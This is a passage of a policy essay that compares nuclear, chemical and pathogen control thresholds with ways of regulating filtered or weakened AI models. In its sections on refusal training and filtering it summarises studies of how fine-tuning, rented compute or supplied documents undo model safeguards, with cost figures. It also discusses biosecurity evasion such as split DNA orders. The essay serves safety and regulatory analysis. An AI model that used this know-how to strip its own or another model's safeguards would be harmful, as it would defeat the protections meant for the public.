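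Kemp and colleagues argue that the threshold is too high. They estimate from published data that uranium enriched above about 12% could be used in a practical weapon without further enrichment. Because their claim concerns residual capability, it hardly depends on the remaining tenth of the enrichment work. If they are right, "indirect-use" is the wrong label for much of the HALEU range. They consider this urgent because the scale of HALEU use is changing. The US government was funding more than ten reactor concepts with cores of several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of HALEU, so a single reactor might contain enough for a weapon.

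Kemp and colleagues recommend limiting power-reactor fuel to below 10% or 12% enrichment, and say many reactor designs could proceed under that limit with only modest economic consequences. If governments allow higher enrichments, the researchers want large quantities of that fuel protected as strictly as highly enriched uranium, to prevent theft and not merely detect it early. They also ask for a new study by weapons-laboratory experts, and want an independent body to check the result because the Department of Energy subsidises HALEU.

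The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, rejected most of this in an open letter. It pointed out that research reactors worldwide had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It also argued that international safeguards work, and that building a weapon from such fuel would be highly complex and, for some fuel types, impossible. It added that the United States should not redefine an internationally agreed category on its own.

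The 60-year record is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from research reactors and the concern is about power reactors, which would hold far more material. The society also accuses Kemp and colleagues of calling material weapons-usable merely because it has a finite critical mass, but they explicitly exclude enrichments so low that the necessary mass would be impractical. The society's point about acting alone is stronger, because a country that treated 15% fuel as weapons material while its trading partners treated it as ordinary fuel would burden its own industry and might achieve little abroad. The society also objects, with some justification, that the article offers little support for its claim that countries with HALEU would be "only days away from a bomb".

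Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, also found the technical case unconvincing, but their policy argument doesn't depend on that. They want the limit set by a risk-benefit appraisal that allows useful applications while keeping the risk of proliferation acceptable, and they expect a lower limit to have a "real and meaningful" effect on nuclear technology. Hafstad weighed risk against usefulness similarly in 1954. The disagreement is therefore partly about physics and partly about how much a 12% limit would hinder nuclear technology, so someone could accept the 12% estimate and still oppose a 12% limit.

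Jill Hruby replied for the government as head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (Hruby, 2025), she neither accepted nor rejected the lower limit. She wrote that reactor type, enrichment, quantity and fuel form all matter to the risk, which implies that a single percentage cannot settle the question. The NNSA was finalising plans to commission a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Hruby noted that all sides had recommended an NNSA evaluation, but also that such reports are largely classified, so outsiders may never be able to check the answer.

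Since then, attention has moved from the line to how well HALEU is protected. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) considers how much HALEU should count as top-category material, which would bring back something like Hafstad's second number. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of its security rules, with comments due by July 27. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) attacks the overall proposal but calls its stronger protection of HALEU against theft a "bright spot". Lyman works for that organisation, so its approval shows that the NRC has moved towards his position on this point.

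The United States is expanding HALEU production before the rules for it are finished. Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (November 2026) reports that the Department of Energy awarded two companies $900 million each in January to develop domestic production. It cites a June 2026 Carnegie Endowment report that found the American framework for producing, transporting and using HALEU commercially was still under development. According to NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026), the agency is also diluting surplus highly enriched uranium to HALEU for industry. The 20% threshold remains in place, and each reactor designed for fuel enriched to 19.75% makes lowering the threshold more expensive.

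### Mixtures under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The problem was harder for the Chemical Weapons Convention (opened for signature in 1993, in force since 1997), because many chemicals that can help make weapons are also in ordinary products. Triethanolamine, for example, is on one of the treaty's lists and in many cosmetics. If the treaty covered every mixture containing a listed chemical, inspectors would have to monitor shampoo factories.

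The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and their close precursors (ingredients for making them), which have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Part A of Schedule 2 lists toxic chemicals, and part B lists precursors. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large volumes.

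Under the treaty's Verification Annex, companies generally need not declare mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical. The Annex applies a restoration test, under which they must declare such a mixture only if the chemical's "ease of recovery" from it, together with the chemical's total weight, poses a risk to the treaty's purpose. The Annex gave no percentages and left them to the Conference of the States Parties, the assembly of all member countries.

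| Chemicals | Mixtures exempt from declaration | Year agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | No low-concentration exemption | – |
| Schedule 2, part A | 1% or less; also up to 10% if the yearly amount is below the level that makes a plant liable to inspection | 2009 |
| Schedule 2, part B | 30% or less | 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | 30% or less | 2000 |

The limits differ because some of the chemicals are more dangerous and some are more common in trade. A part A chemical is dangerous without further processing once someone has recovered it, and smaller amounts matter. For most part A chemicals, a plant becomes liable to inspection at one tonne a year, compared with 10 tonnes for part B and 200 tonnes for Schedule 3. A precursor needs further chemical processing after recovery, which adds another barrier. Precursors and Schedule 3 chemicals are also far more common in trade, and a 1% limit on them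 would cover a great many harmless products.

Governments took three years from the treaty's entry into force to agree on the two 30% limits, and more than twelve to agree on the part A limit. Until they agreed on the part A limit, governments applied their own, so identical plants in different countries could have different duties. The governments disagreed about which plants should have these duties, not about how to measure a chemical's concentration.

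Two other features of the Convention are useful for thinking about variants. First, the limit depends on the duty. Under another decision of 2000, members generally may not export a product containing more than 10% of a part B chemical to a country outside the treaty, unless the product is a packaged consumer good. A 20% mixture is therefore exempt from declaration but not from this export ban. Second, dilution never exempts anyone from the treaty's central prohibition. A 5% mixture made for use in a weapon is as illegal as the pure chemical. The exemption only spares people with lawful purposes paperwork and routine inspections, so a mistaken limit does less damage than it would if the exemption covered the prohibition too.

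### What these lines had that AI lacks

Uranium and chemical thresholds are workable mainly because concentration is a physical property of the item. An inspector can send a sample to a laboratory and get nearly the same number as the owner. Concentration also has a known relation to the effort needed to restore the more hazardous version. For uranium, anyone can calculate how much enrichment work remains at 5% or at 20%, and chemists can judge how hard it is to recover a substance from a mixture. Both sides of the HALEU dispute agree on what 19.75% means, but they disagree about what people can do with the material as it is and what limit is worth the burden.

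There is no agreed way to measure the concentration of hazardous knowledge in a model. An inspector cannot sample the weights and calculate what percentage of them is virology. The share of hazardous documents in the training data is one possible measure, but it does not establish how much the model knows. A larger model may learn more from the same documents, and a model that never saw them may work out some of their content from general science.

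A test score comes closer because it at least describes the finished model, but it doesn't reliably show how hard it would be to restore the hazardous capability. Uranium at 5% always needs the same further enrichment, no matter who diluted it or how. Two model variants could both score 5% on a test of hazardous capability, one because its developer trained it to refuse and the other because it never learned the subject. Restoring the first might cost a few hundred dollars, as removing Llama 2-Chat's safety training did, while the second might need specialist data and much more computing.

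The uneven relation between concentration and effort does carry over to AI, at least as a warning. Uranium at 20% still needs about a tenth of the enrichment work to reach weapon-grade, while Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at about 1% of training compute. In computing effort, a variant that differs from its original only by some fine-tuning may therefore be closer to that original than 20% uranium is to weapon-grade. It can look much weaker on a test even though nearly all the computing work is already in its weights. Restoring the original's capabilities takes more than compute, though.

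Re-enriching diluted uranium is also easier to monitor than restoring a model's hazardous capabilities. Enrichment requires a large plant, which few countries have, and in November 2026 the Arms Control Association reported on three new Chinese plants based on satellite images. Fine-tuning a model requires only processors that anyone can rent, and most people who rent them use them for harmless purposes.

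Quantity limits would work even less well for AI models. Hafstad's cap made sense because a country that received 10 kilograms of uranium had only that much until somebody sent more. Anyone with one copy of a model's weights can make a thousand, and the first copy is as capable as all of them together, so no amount of a model is too small to matter. Inspections timed to catch the loss of a significant quantity would not help either, because stealing the weights by copying them leaves the originals in place. Quantity limits are more plausible for computing power, since chips are physical objects that people can count.

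Without a measurable quantity, a regulator can still state the condition it cares about and require the developer to show that it is met. The NRC's 2026 proposal does this for sabotage of power reactors by having the operator analyse whether attackers could cause a release of radiation above a set dose. If they could not, even with no guards, alarms or staff intervening, the plant would be exempt from most of the main security rule. If the operator's case relied on such active measures, the applicable parts of the rule would still bind the plant, and its duties would centre on keeping those measures working. Regulators could draw the same distinction between a model that lacks a hazardous capability and one whose developer blocks it with a classifier, although engineers can analyse a reactor far more reliably than anyone can yet analyse a model.

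## Weakening that can be reversed: pathogen strains and filtered models

Laboratories weaken a pathogen by changing the organism, so regulators can't measure the weakening as a percentage, the way they measure uranium enrichment. American regulators judge weakened strains one at a time, and their rules include a clause for strains that someone later makes dangerous again. Some AI developers similarly weaken a model by keeping hazardous material out of its training data. Whether the same clause could work for these models depends on how hard the weakening is to reverse and whether anyone would notice the reversal.

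### Weakened strains under the select agent rules

The US government regulates who may possess, use and transfer the pathogens and toxins it calls "select agents". The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists those that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture has matching rules for threats to animals and plants. Laboratories that hold select agents must register and accept inspections. The HHS rule, published online in the government's eCFR as *HHS select agents and toxins* (August 2026 version), has 36 entries, from Ebola viruses to ricin, and also covers genetically modified forms of everything on the list. A weakened ("attenuated") strain therefore faces the same controls as the original until HHS excludes it.

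The rule excludes killed organisms automatically, although a laboratory that inactivates a pathogen must use a validated procedure and confirm by testing that nothing viable is left. A weakened strain is still alive, so excluding it requires a written application with scientific evidence. HHS may then exclude the strain if it "does not pose a severe threat to public health and safety", which is a test of absolute capability.

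The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* lists what an application should contain. Some of the evidence concerns the strain as it is now: a record of causing no disease, the genetic changes that weakened it, and measurements from tests on animals or plants. The applicant should also show that the changes rarely reverse on their own, and explain how hard it would be to engineer the strain back to full virulence, its natural capacity to cause disease. In the earlier notation, these last two points concern C*(v, k), though the FAQ sets no budget k for the engineering.

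In *Review of Requests to Exclude Attenuated Strains of Select Agents*, Smith, Gangadharam and colleagues explain that applicants show that a strain is safe by demonstrating that it poses no greater risk than a harmless relative that is not on the select agent list. The EU Code's comparison with a "safe reference model" works in much the same way.

A committee of scientists from several federal agencies reviews each request, and a director at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) decides. The Department of Agriculture must also agree if it regulates the agent too. Smith and colleagues, who work for the CDC, count 79 requests between 2003 and 2017, of which the agency approved 60 and refused 19. The most common reason for refusal was too little data on how far the applicant had weakened the strain or toxin. By the end of 2017, 20 of the 46 agents that HHS regulated, alone or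 jointly, had at least one excluded strain or subtype.

Smith and colleagues suggest that exclusions encourage laboratories to choose safer strains. They point out that academic institutions made 80% of exclusion requests but were only 32% of registered organisations. This is weak evidence, since nobody knows which strains these laboratories would have used if exclusions had not been available. It does show that researchers will gather data and wait for a decision if approval would exempt them from the rules.

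### The restoration clause

An exclusion is permanent unless someone subjects the strain to "any manipulation that restores or enhances its virulence or toxic activity", which brings the resulting agent back under the rules. The clause applies regardless of method or intent, and only to the modified strain, so other laboratories can keep using the excluded one. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, whoever holds the restored strain must follow all the rules, including getting approval before certain experiments. The eCFR has the same clause for agents that the two departments regulate jointly.

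In 2024, the CDC applied the clause to modified versions of Candid No. 1, a vaccine strain of the Junín virus, which is on the HHS list as a South American hemorrhagic fever virus. The vaccine strain had been free of the controls since February 7, 2003. On March 20, 2024, a journal published a study of modified versions that had regained virulence. The committee reviewed the data and agreed that these versions were more virulent in laboratory animals. The CDC made its decision on May 3, according to its Federal Register notice, which the Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 SA Grams* (2024) dates to December 26. The program's *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions* also refers to an August 2023 notice about a reverted strain of *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever.

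The CDC took about six weeks to decide on Candid No. 1 and announced its decision nine months after the study was published. That delay may be acceptable for an organism that few people can handle, but people could download a restored AI model any number of times in that time.

### Refusal training, unlearning and filtering

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. A developer who wants a less hazardous model can act before or after this stage.

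Refusal training and unlearning both happen after pretraining. Refusal training leaves the hazardous knowledge in the weights, while unlearning tries to make it unusable. One unlearning method, circuit breaking, trains small additions to the network that scramble its internal activity on hazardous text but leave it unchanged on harmless text.

Even when training data is filtered before pretraining, the model may still learn part of the hazardous subject from documents the filter missed or from neighbouring fields. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, point out that a filter only estimates which documents teach the unwanted subject, and that removing more documents also removes more useful material.

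These differences affect how easily people can restore the capability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact. Further fine-tuning can remove the wrapper quickly. If filtering has worked, the model has no hidden ability to recover, so an attacker has to teach it the subject, which takes suitable text and more computing.

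### How long filtering held in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the full dataset and the others on versions without documents on dual-use biology.

Their filter sent any document containing at least two words from a keyword list to a classifier, which checked whether the text was actually about the unwanted subject. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, and running it took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version dropped every document the keyword list had flagged, about 8% of those in the main training stage.

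The researchers tested the models on a public multiple-choice test of facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that models could answer by such tricks. They also built a version in which the model could not compare the options, and on that version the filtered models scored about chance. The researchers saw no decline in the filtered models' performance on unrelated subjects.

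They then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens about the removed subject, over up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models protected by circuit breaking.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on harmless encyclopedia articles. The circuit-breaking protection quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. A company that fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on its own documents could therefore restore the hazardous capability without knowing it.

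Even so, O'Brien and colleagues call 300 million tokens "not a very large amount". Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that renting the computing for an attack of this size costs about $50, and they treat such an attack as enough to undo the filtering.

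The $50 covers only computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be the main obstacle, because the public datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. They think an attacker's dataset could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Genuinely dangerous material might be even harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

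Two other limits affect how much a regulator could rely on these results. The models were much less capable than leading ones of the same size, and a stronger model might relearn the subject faster. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, trained without toxic text, and found that they were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. They suspect this is because a model doesn't need rare facts to be abusive. Filtering may also work poorly against cyberattacks, since finding flaws in software takes general programming skill, which a developer wants the model to keep.

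### Newer measurements of restoration cost

Two studies from late 2026 give more exact figures. Glarou and Jaggi tried to strengthen filtering by suppressing the unwanted subject during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters on text after removing the most medical fifth of it. Each ordinary training step adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. After every 50 of these steps, they added one that made the model's predictions of medical text worse.

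They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model with filtering alone needed about 100,000 tokens. Unlearning added after pretraining raised this to 150,000, and suppression during pretraining raised it to 2.09 million, about 20 times the figure for filtering alone. Suppression's advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in the smallest model. Performance on general text hardly changed, though it fell somewhat on biology, the subject closest to medicine.

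These are still small amounts of text. Glarou and Jaggi trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so 2.09 million tokens is roughly 0.01% of their largest model's pretraining data. Their figure for filtering alone is also thousands of times lower than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The smaller models may explain part of the gap, but the two teams also measured different things. A model can probably learn to predict the wording of medical papers well before it can answer questions about particular facts. An estimate of the training needed to restore a capability is therefore of little use unless the regulator states which score counts as restored.

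Maiwald and colleagues studied data filtering in protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins and can help predict the effects of mutations. Scientists usually release such models with open weights. The team trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins but barely changed their other performance, and the effect was larger in bigger models.

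The losses were uneven, however. In the largest model, most of the loss was on a single family of viruses, and the model still predicted the effects of mutations in some other families almost as well as before. An average score could therefore hide considerable remaining capability for the virus a regulator was worried about.

Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance at every model size. Larger models cost more to restore, but the computing for the largest cost only $47 to $79. Pretraining that model took about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, and the fine-tuning took less than half a percent of that.

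| Safeguard | Model | Fine-tuning to undo it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion parameters | Less than $200 of computing | Lermen and colleagues |
| Filtering | Language model, 6.9 billion, biology | Up to 305 million tokens; about $50 of computing, plus the data | O'Brien and colleagues; cost from Maiwald and colleagues |
| Filtering | Protein model, 3 billion | $47 to $79 of computing, plus the data | Maiwald and colleagues |
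| Filtering | Language model, 1 billion, medicine | 100,000 tokens | Glarou and Jaggi |
| Filtering, then unlearning | The same | 150,000 tokens | Glarou and Jaggi |
| Filtering with suppression in pretraining | The same | 2.09 million tokens | Glarou and Jaggi |

At these prices, computing costs alone would stop hardly anyone from undoing filtering or refusal training. Filtering is not necessarily cheaper to undo, since the figure for refusal training comes from Llama 2-Chat 70B, which is about ten times the size of the model in *Deep Ignorance*.

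### Evo 2 and the missing comparison

Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA sequences. As a safety measure, its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, took a similar measure with its open version.

In 2025 Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes its developers had excluded, and some of its dual-use capabilities improved. This shows that the exclusion did not permanently prevent the model from learning about such viruses. It does not show how much of the lost capability came back because, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering. If an unfiltered version would have scored 60% on some test, a rise from 20% to 30% would be a small recovery. If it would have scored 32%, the same rise would be almost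 complete. (These scores are invented.)

Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model. A regulator could ask for such a pair, but for a large model this would mean paying for pretraining twice and creating the hazardous version just to measure the safer one. Pairs of smaller models are a cheaper substitute if the results hold at larger sizes. Encouragingly, Maiwald and colleagues found that as models grew, filtering had more effect and cost more to undo, but their largest model had only 3 billion parameters.

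### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who has technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have built a comparable model from scratch. These resources set the restoration budget k, which is far larger than in the academic studies. The danger threshold T was the High level in OpenAI's policy.

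The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its other abilities. They then trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

A released model's test score can understate its capabilities. On a test covering the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. On tests of finding errors in laboratory procedures, where refusal had not been the main obstacle, it stayed below the experts even with extra training.

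In biology, the fine-tuned model generally scored lower than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already rated below the High level. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and matched it on average in tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. Fine-tuning barely improved its hacking. The model struggled to manage its time, use its tools and persist with promising approaches, and without hints it failed every exercise on a simulated network. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

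OpenAI also considered marginal risk, and found that another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b's score on most of the biology tests. But OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, so the comparison understates what attackers could do with the others. Giving every model the same fine-tuning would probably have made gpt-oss look like a smaller addition to the risk, though it would also have shown that the existing risk was higher.

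The study was a much weaker test of filtering. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. The model still scored about the same in biology as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut this way. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the cut brought no easy gain in safety, but also that attackers might gain little from quickly adding more biology data. They did not test this by putting the removed documents back, a step they list among those that might have made the model more capable.

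Halving some datasets is also very different from removing a subject as thoroughly as possible, because a model can learn a good deal from the remaining half. Both gpt-oss and the models in *Deep Ignorance* are filtered models, but on this evidence only the *Deep Ignorance* models lost much of their knowledge. A regulator should therefore give little weight to the word "filtered" in a developer's description.

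The favourable result applied to a model from August 2025 and to the methods OpenAI tried then. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Supplying the missing information at the time of use

A user can get around filtering without fine-tuning by giving the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the relevant summary. Given the summary, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it resist this attack, but every defence the researchers tried failed when they combined fine-tuning with the summaries.

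A model with web access can look for such documents itself. OpenAI trained its biology version of gpt-oss to browse because browsing had substantially improved results on biological risk tests in its earlier work.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the information with a search tool could read it without the model, so the model may add little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so when a person needs to combine many papers, adapt a procedure or find out why an experiment failed, because much of the difficulty then lies in understanding the documents. Their test doesn't resolve this question, since each summary already contained the answer. A real user would have to know which document to supply, and a model that knows little about the subject might be poor at suggesting one.

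O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer running a filtered model on its own servers could connect it to a library of dual-use knowledge for trusted users and withhold the library from everyone else. Nobody can enforce this division once the weights are published. Tests of a filtered open-weight model should therefore include a version with relevant documents and a search tool, since attackers can have both.

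### Can regulators copy the pathogen clause?

The application procedure would be fairly easy to adapt. A developer seeking an exclusion for a filtered model would describe what it removed and how, report the results of fine-tuning attacks at a stated budget, and show how the model performs when a user supplies documents. Developers have usually disclosed less than this. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering their data but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

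An application to exclude a filtered model would need to address a risk that has no parallel in biology. Restoring a weakened pathogen requires changing the organism, but someone could restore knowledge filtered out of a model by giving it a textbook chapter, without changing the model. A clause about "manipulation" would not cover this, and the regulator would have to deal with the risk before granting the exclusion.

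Enforcement is the larger problem. Officials know where registered laboratories are and inspect them. The Federal Select Agent Program issued 208 final inspection reports in 2023. People who download a model do not register, so an inspector would have no reason to visit them.

This contrast is real but easy to overstate. An exclusion frees a strain from the select agent rules, so a laboratory that holds only excluded strains need not register. For Candid No. 1, the committee reviewed a published study, which suggests that the authorities relied on scientists reporting their work openly. Much of the protection exists because restoring a weakened strain requires a laboratory and trained people. Many of those people work at institutions where other rules still apply, such as the National Institutes of Health guidelines on recombinant DNA. Fine-tuning a model requires far less equipment, and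 no comparable institution oversees most of the people who do it.

A regulator could respond by placing the duty on whoever restores the capability. The pathogen clause already works this way, because it applies to the resulting agent regardless of who created the excluded strain. Under an AI version, anyone who restored an excluded model would have to follow whatever licensing, reporting or distribution rules applied to the original. The developer of the filtered model and anyone who used it unmodified would be exempt from those rules.

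Such a legal duty would affect people who act openly. Wallace and colleagues note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, and companies sell fine-tuned models under their own names. The duty would give these people and companies a reason to stop or comply, and would give websites that host models a basis for removing restored copies. It might also help investigators establish who was responsible after an incident.

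The duty to report restored models works only if restorers come forward or someone finds them. A person planning an attack has no reason to report a $50 fine-tuning run, and may live in a country without the rule. Detection may also come too late, because a restored model can spread as quickly as the original download. The duty is therefore a useful addition to a test of restoration cost before release, but should not replace that test.

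Honest users would have trouble knowing when the duty applied to them. A laboratory that deliberately modifies a listed pathogen knows it is working with one, but a hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical records may not know that it has raised the model's score on a virology test. The clause would be fairest for models that keep their protection under ordinary fine-tuning, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did and the circuit-breaking ones did not. Even then, the regulator would need to provide an inexpensive test or a list of clearly permitted activities.

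When the study showed that people could restore the virulence of the vaccine strain Candid No. 1, the CDC controlled the restored versions and left the vaccine strain excluded. This was reasonable if restoration still took expertise and a laboratory, but the same choice would be harder to defend for a model. If a new method let anyone restore an excluded model cheaply, the regulator should reconsider the exclusion. Ending the exclusion would not recall published weights, but it could stop companies from selling the model and prevent the developer from releasing its successor on the same terms.

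The developer of a hosted model can also limit who fine-tunes it and test the results, so it could do much of the enforcement that inspectors do for laboratories. If the weights are to be published, a filtered model should have to withstand a demanding k before release, and whether it does may depend on how scarce the removed data is. Anyone can download viral protein sequences from public databases, so an attacker who wants to restore them to a filtered protein model has to pay for little besides computing. The case for excluding a filtered model from the controls is stronger when an attacker would have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find an expert to replace the removed data.

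## Parts of a controlled whole: genome fragments and partial models

A filtered model is a complete model that knows less about one subject. Other reduced-risk variants are incomplete. A laboratory may receive a stretch of a virus's genome, for example, or a developer may publish a small model and keep the large one. A regulator could have three reasons to control such a part as strictly as the whole:

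- The part is hazardous alone. A toxin gene is a tiny fraction of the organism it came from, but it may be the only part that matters. The American select agent rules therefore cover DNA that encodes a working form of a listed toxin.
- People can assemble it with other parts. Each piece is harmless, and the danger lies in somebody collecting the set.
- It shortens the way to the whole. Ordinary reactor fuel is no use in a bomb, but most of the enrichment work is already done.

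The restoration test from earlier can cover all three if it includes what else an attacker could get. Let E stand for everything else available, p for the part, and k and T for the restoration budget and danger threshold as before. The part makes the difference if

C*(E, k) < T but C*(E + p, k) ≥ T

Testing the part by itself means assuming that E is empty, so it can detect only a part that is hazardous alone. If E already reaches T without the part, controlling the part raises the disputed question of marginal risk.

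### The 20% ceiling on smallpox DNA

Variola, the virus that causes smallpox, officially survives at only two repository sites. A World Health Organization (WHO) advisory committee oversees research on the live virus and, according to WHO, the distribution of its DNA to other researchers under specific rules. The DNA is much less dangerous than the virus. By 1979, experts had concluded that poxvirus DNA should not be considered infectious and that variola DNA did not need the precautions required for live virus. So the main reason to limit fragments is that people might assemble them.

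According to Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox*, the committee proposed in 2004 to let laboratories around the world work with fragments of up to 20% of the variola genome. The committee's report, WHO (2004), referred the recommendations on distributing variola DNA to a biosafety group and then to another committee, which would make the final decision.

A percentage is easy to check, but it is only a proxy because it treats every stretch of the genome alike, and some stretches presumably matter more than others. The ceiling also needs to count everything a laboratory holds, since a ceiling on each fragment would not stop the laboratory from collecting five different fragments. Even then, five laboratories could each hold a different fifth of the genome. A central body that knows who has received what can notice this, which is a good reason to combine a ceiling with supervised distribution.

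Supervising distribution helps less once people can make the DNA themselves. In 2015 WHO convened two expert groups on synthetic biology and smallpox. The second concluded that cheap, widely available synthesis had raised the risk of smallpox returning, and called for the recommendations on variola DNA to be revised urgently. It also wanted governments to back them with national law.

Two years later a company announced that a Canadian scientist had synthesised horsepox, a relative of variola, as part of a project to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017) describes this as the first synthesis from scratch of any virus in their group. Regulators could no longer treat assembly as theoretical. WHO's *Preparedness in the event of a smallpox outbreak* (2017) notes that WHO has since updated its recommendations on distributing, handling and synthesising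 variola DNA.

### How short a piece should suppliers screen?

Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that build it from a sequence the customer sends. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a worrying match, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

A rule can set the minimum length of an order that a supplier must screen. It can also set the window, the length of the stretch that the software compares as it moves along a longer order. American policy has been moving from 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) towards 50. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises the voluntary federal guidance of 2023, which recommended a 50-nucleotide window. The 2024 framework, which applied to buyers with federal research funding, began at 200 and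 was due to drop to 50 on October 13, 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

The argument for a limit of 50 is that it is harder to evade. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes the change as closing "exploitation gaps". Someone staying below the limit would need about four times as many pieces for the same length of DNA, and each extra piece adds work and chances for error.

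The drawback is more false alarms, mostly because harmless organisms share stretches of DNA with dangerous relatives. A long window usually contains enough differences to tell the two apart, while a short one may fall entirely within a shared stretch. Unrelated sequences will almost never match exactly by chance, since with four possible letters at each position there are about 10^30 different sequences of 50 nucleotides.

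Suppose a supplier fills 100,000 harmless orders a year, a 200-nucleotide window flags 0.5% of them, and a 50-nucleotide window flags 2% (all invented figures). The shorter window would increase the number of harmless orders staff have to investigate from 500 to 2,000, making a single malicious order harder to spot. Gammack, writing as a supplier in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, says that screening is already costly and delays some orders. A much lower limit would also cover the short strands, mostly under 50 nucleotides, that laboratories use every day to copy or detect DNA.

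No length limit solves the problem of split orders, in which a customer divides a sequence among several suppliers so that none sees the whole. A shorter limit helps only if each piece is long enough to screen and still recognisable as hazardous, and Gammack warns that AI may help people divide a design into pieces that are not. AEI therefore recommends that suppliers share information about orders, so that they can review everything a customer has bought instead of one order at a time. Suppliers would have to reveal something about their customers' research to competitors or to a trusted intermediary, and customers may object.

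### The American rules in late 2026

In May 2025, an executive order required federal agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework. The replacement was late, and Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had still not appeared by October 2, 2026, eleven days before screening was due to shift from checking what a sequence resembles to checking what it does.

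The White House issued the new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, and the policy will take full effect in October 2027. Suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check who the customer is, and report flagged orders. New benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

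As of December 2026, the United States has set its screening threshold at 50 nucleotides, but the duties are still being phased in. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the policy now replaces the 2024 framework and will replace the relevant parts of the 2023 guidance once fully implemented.

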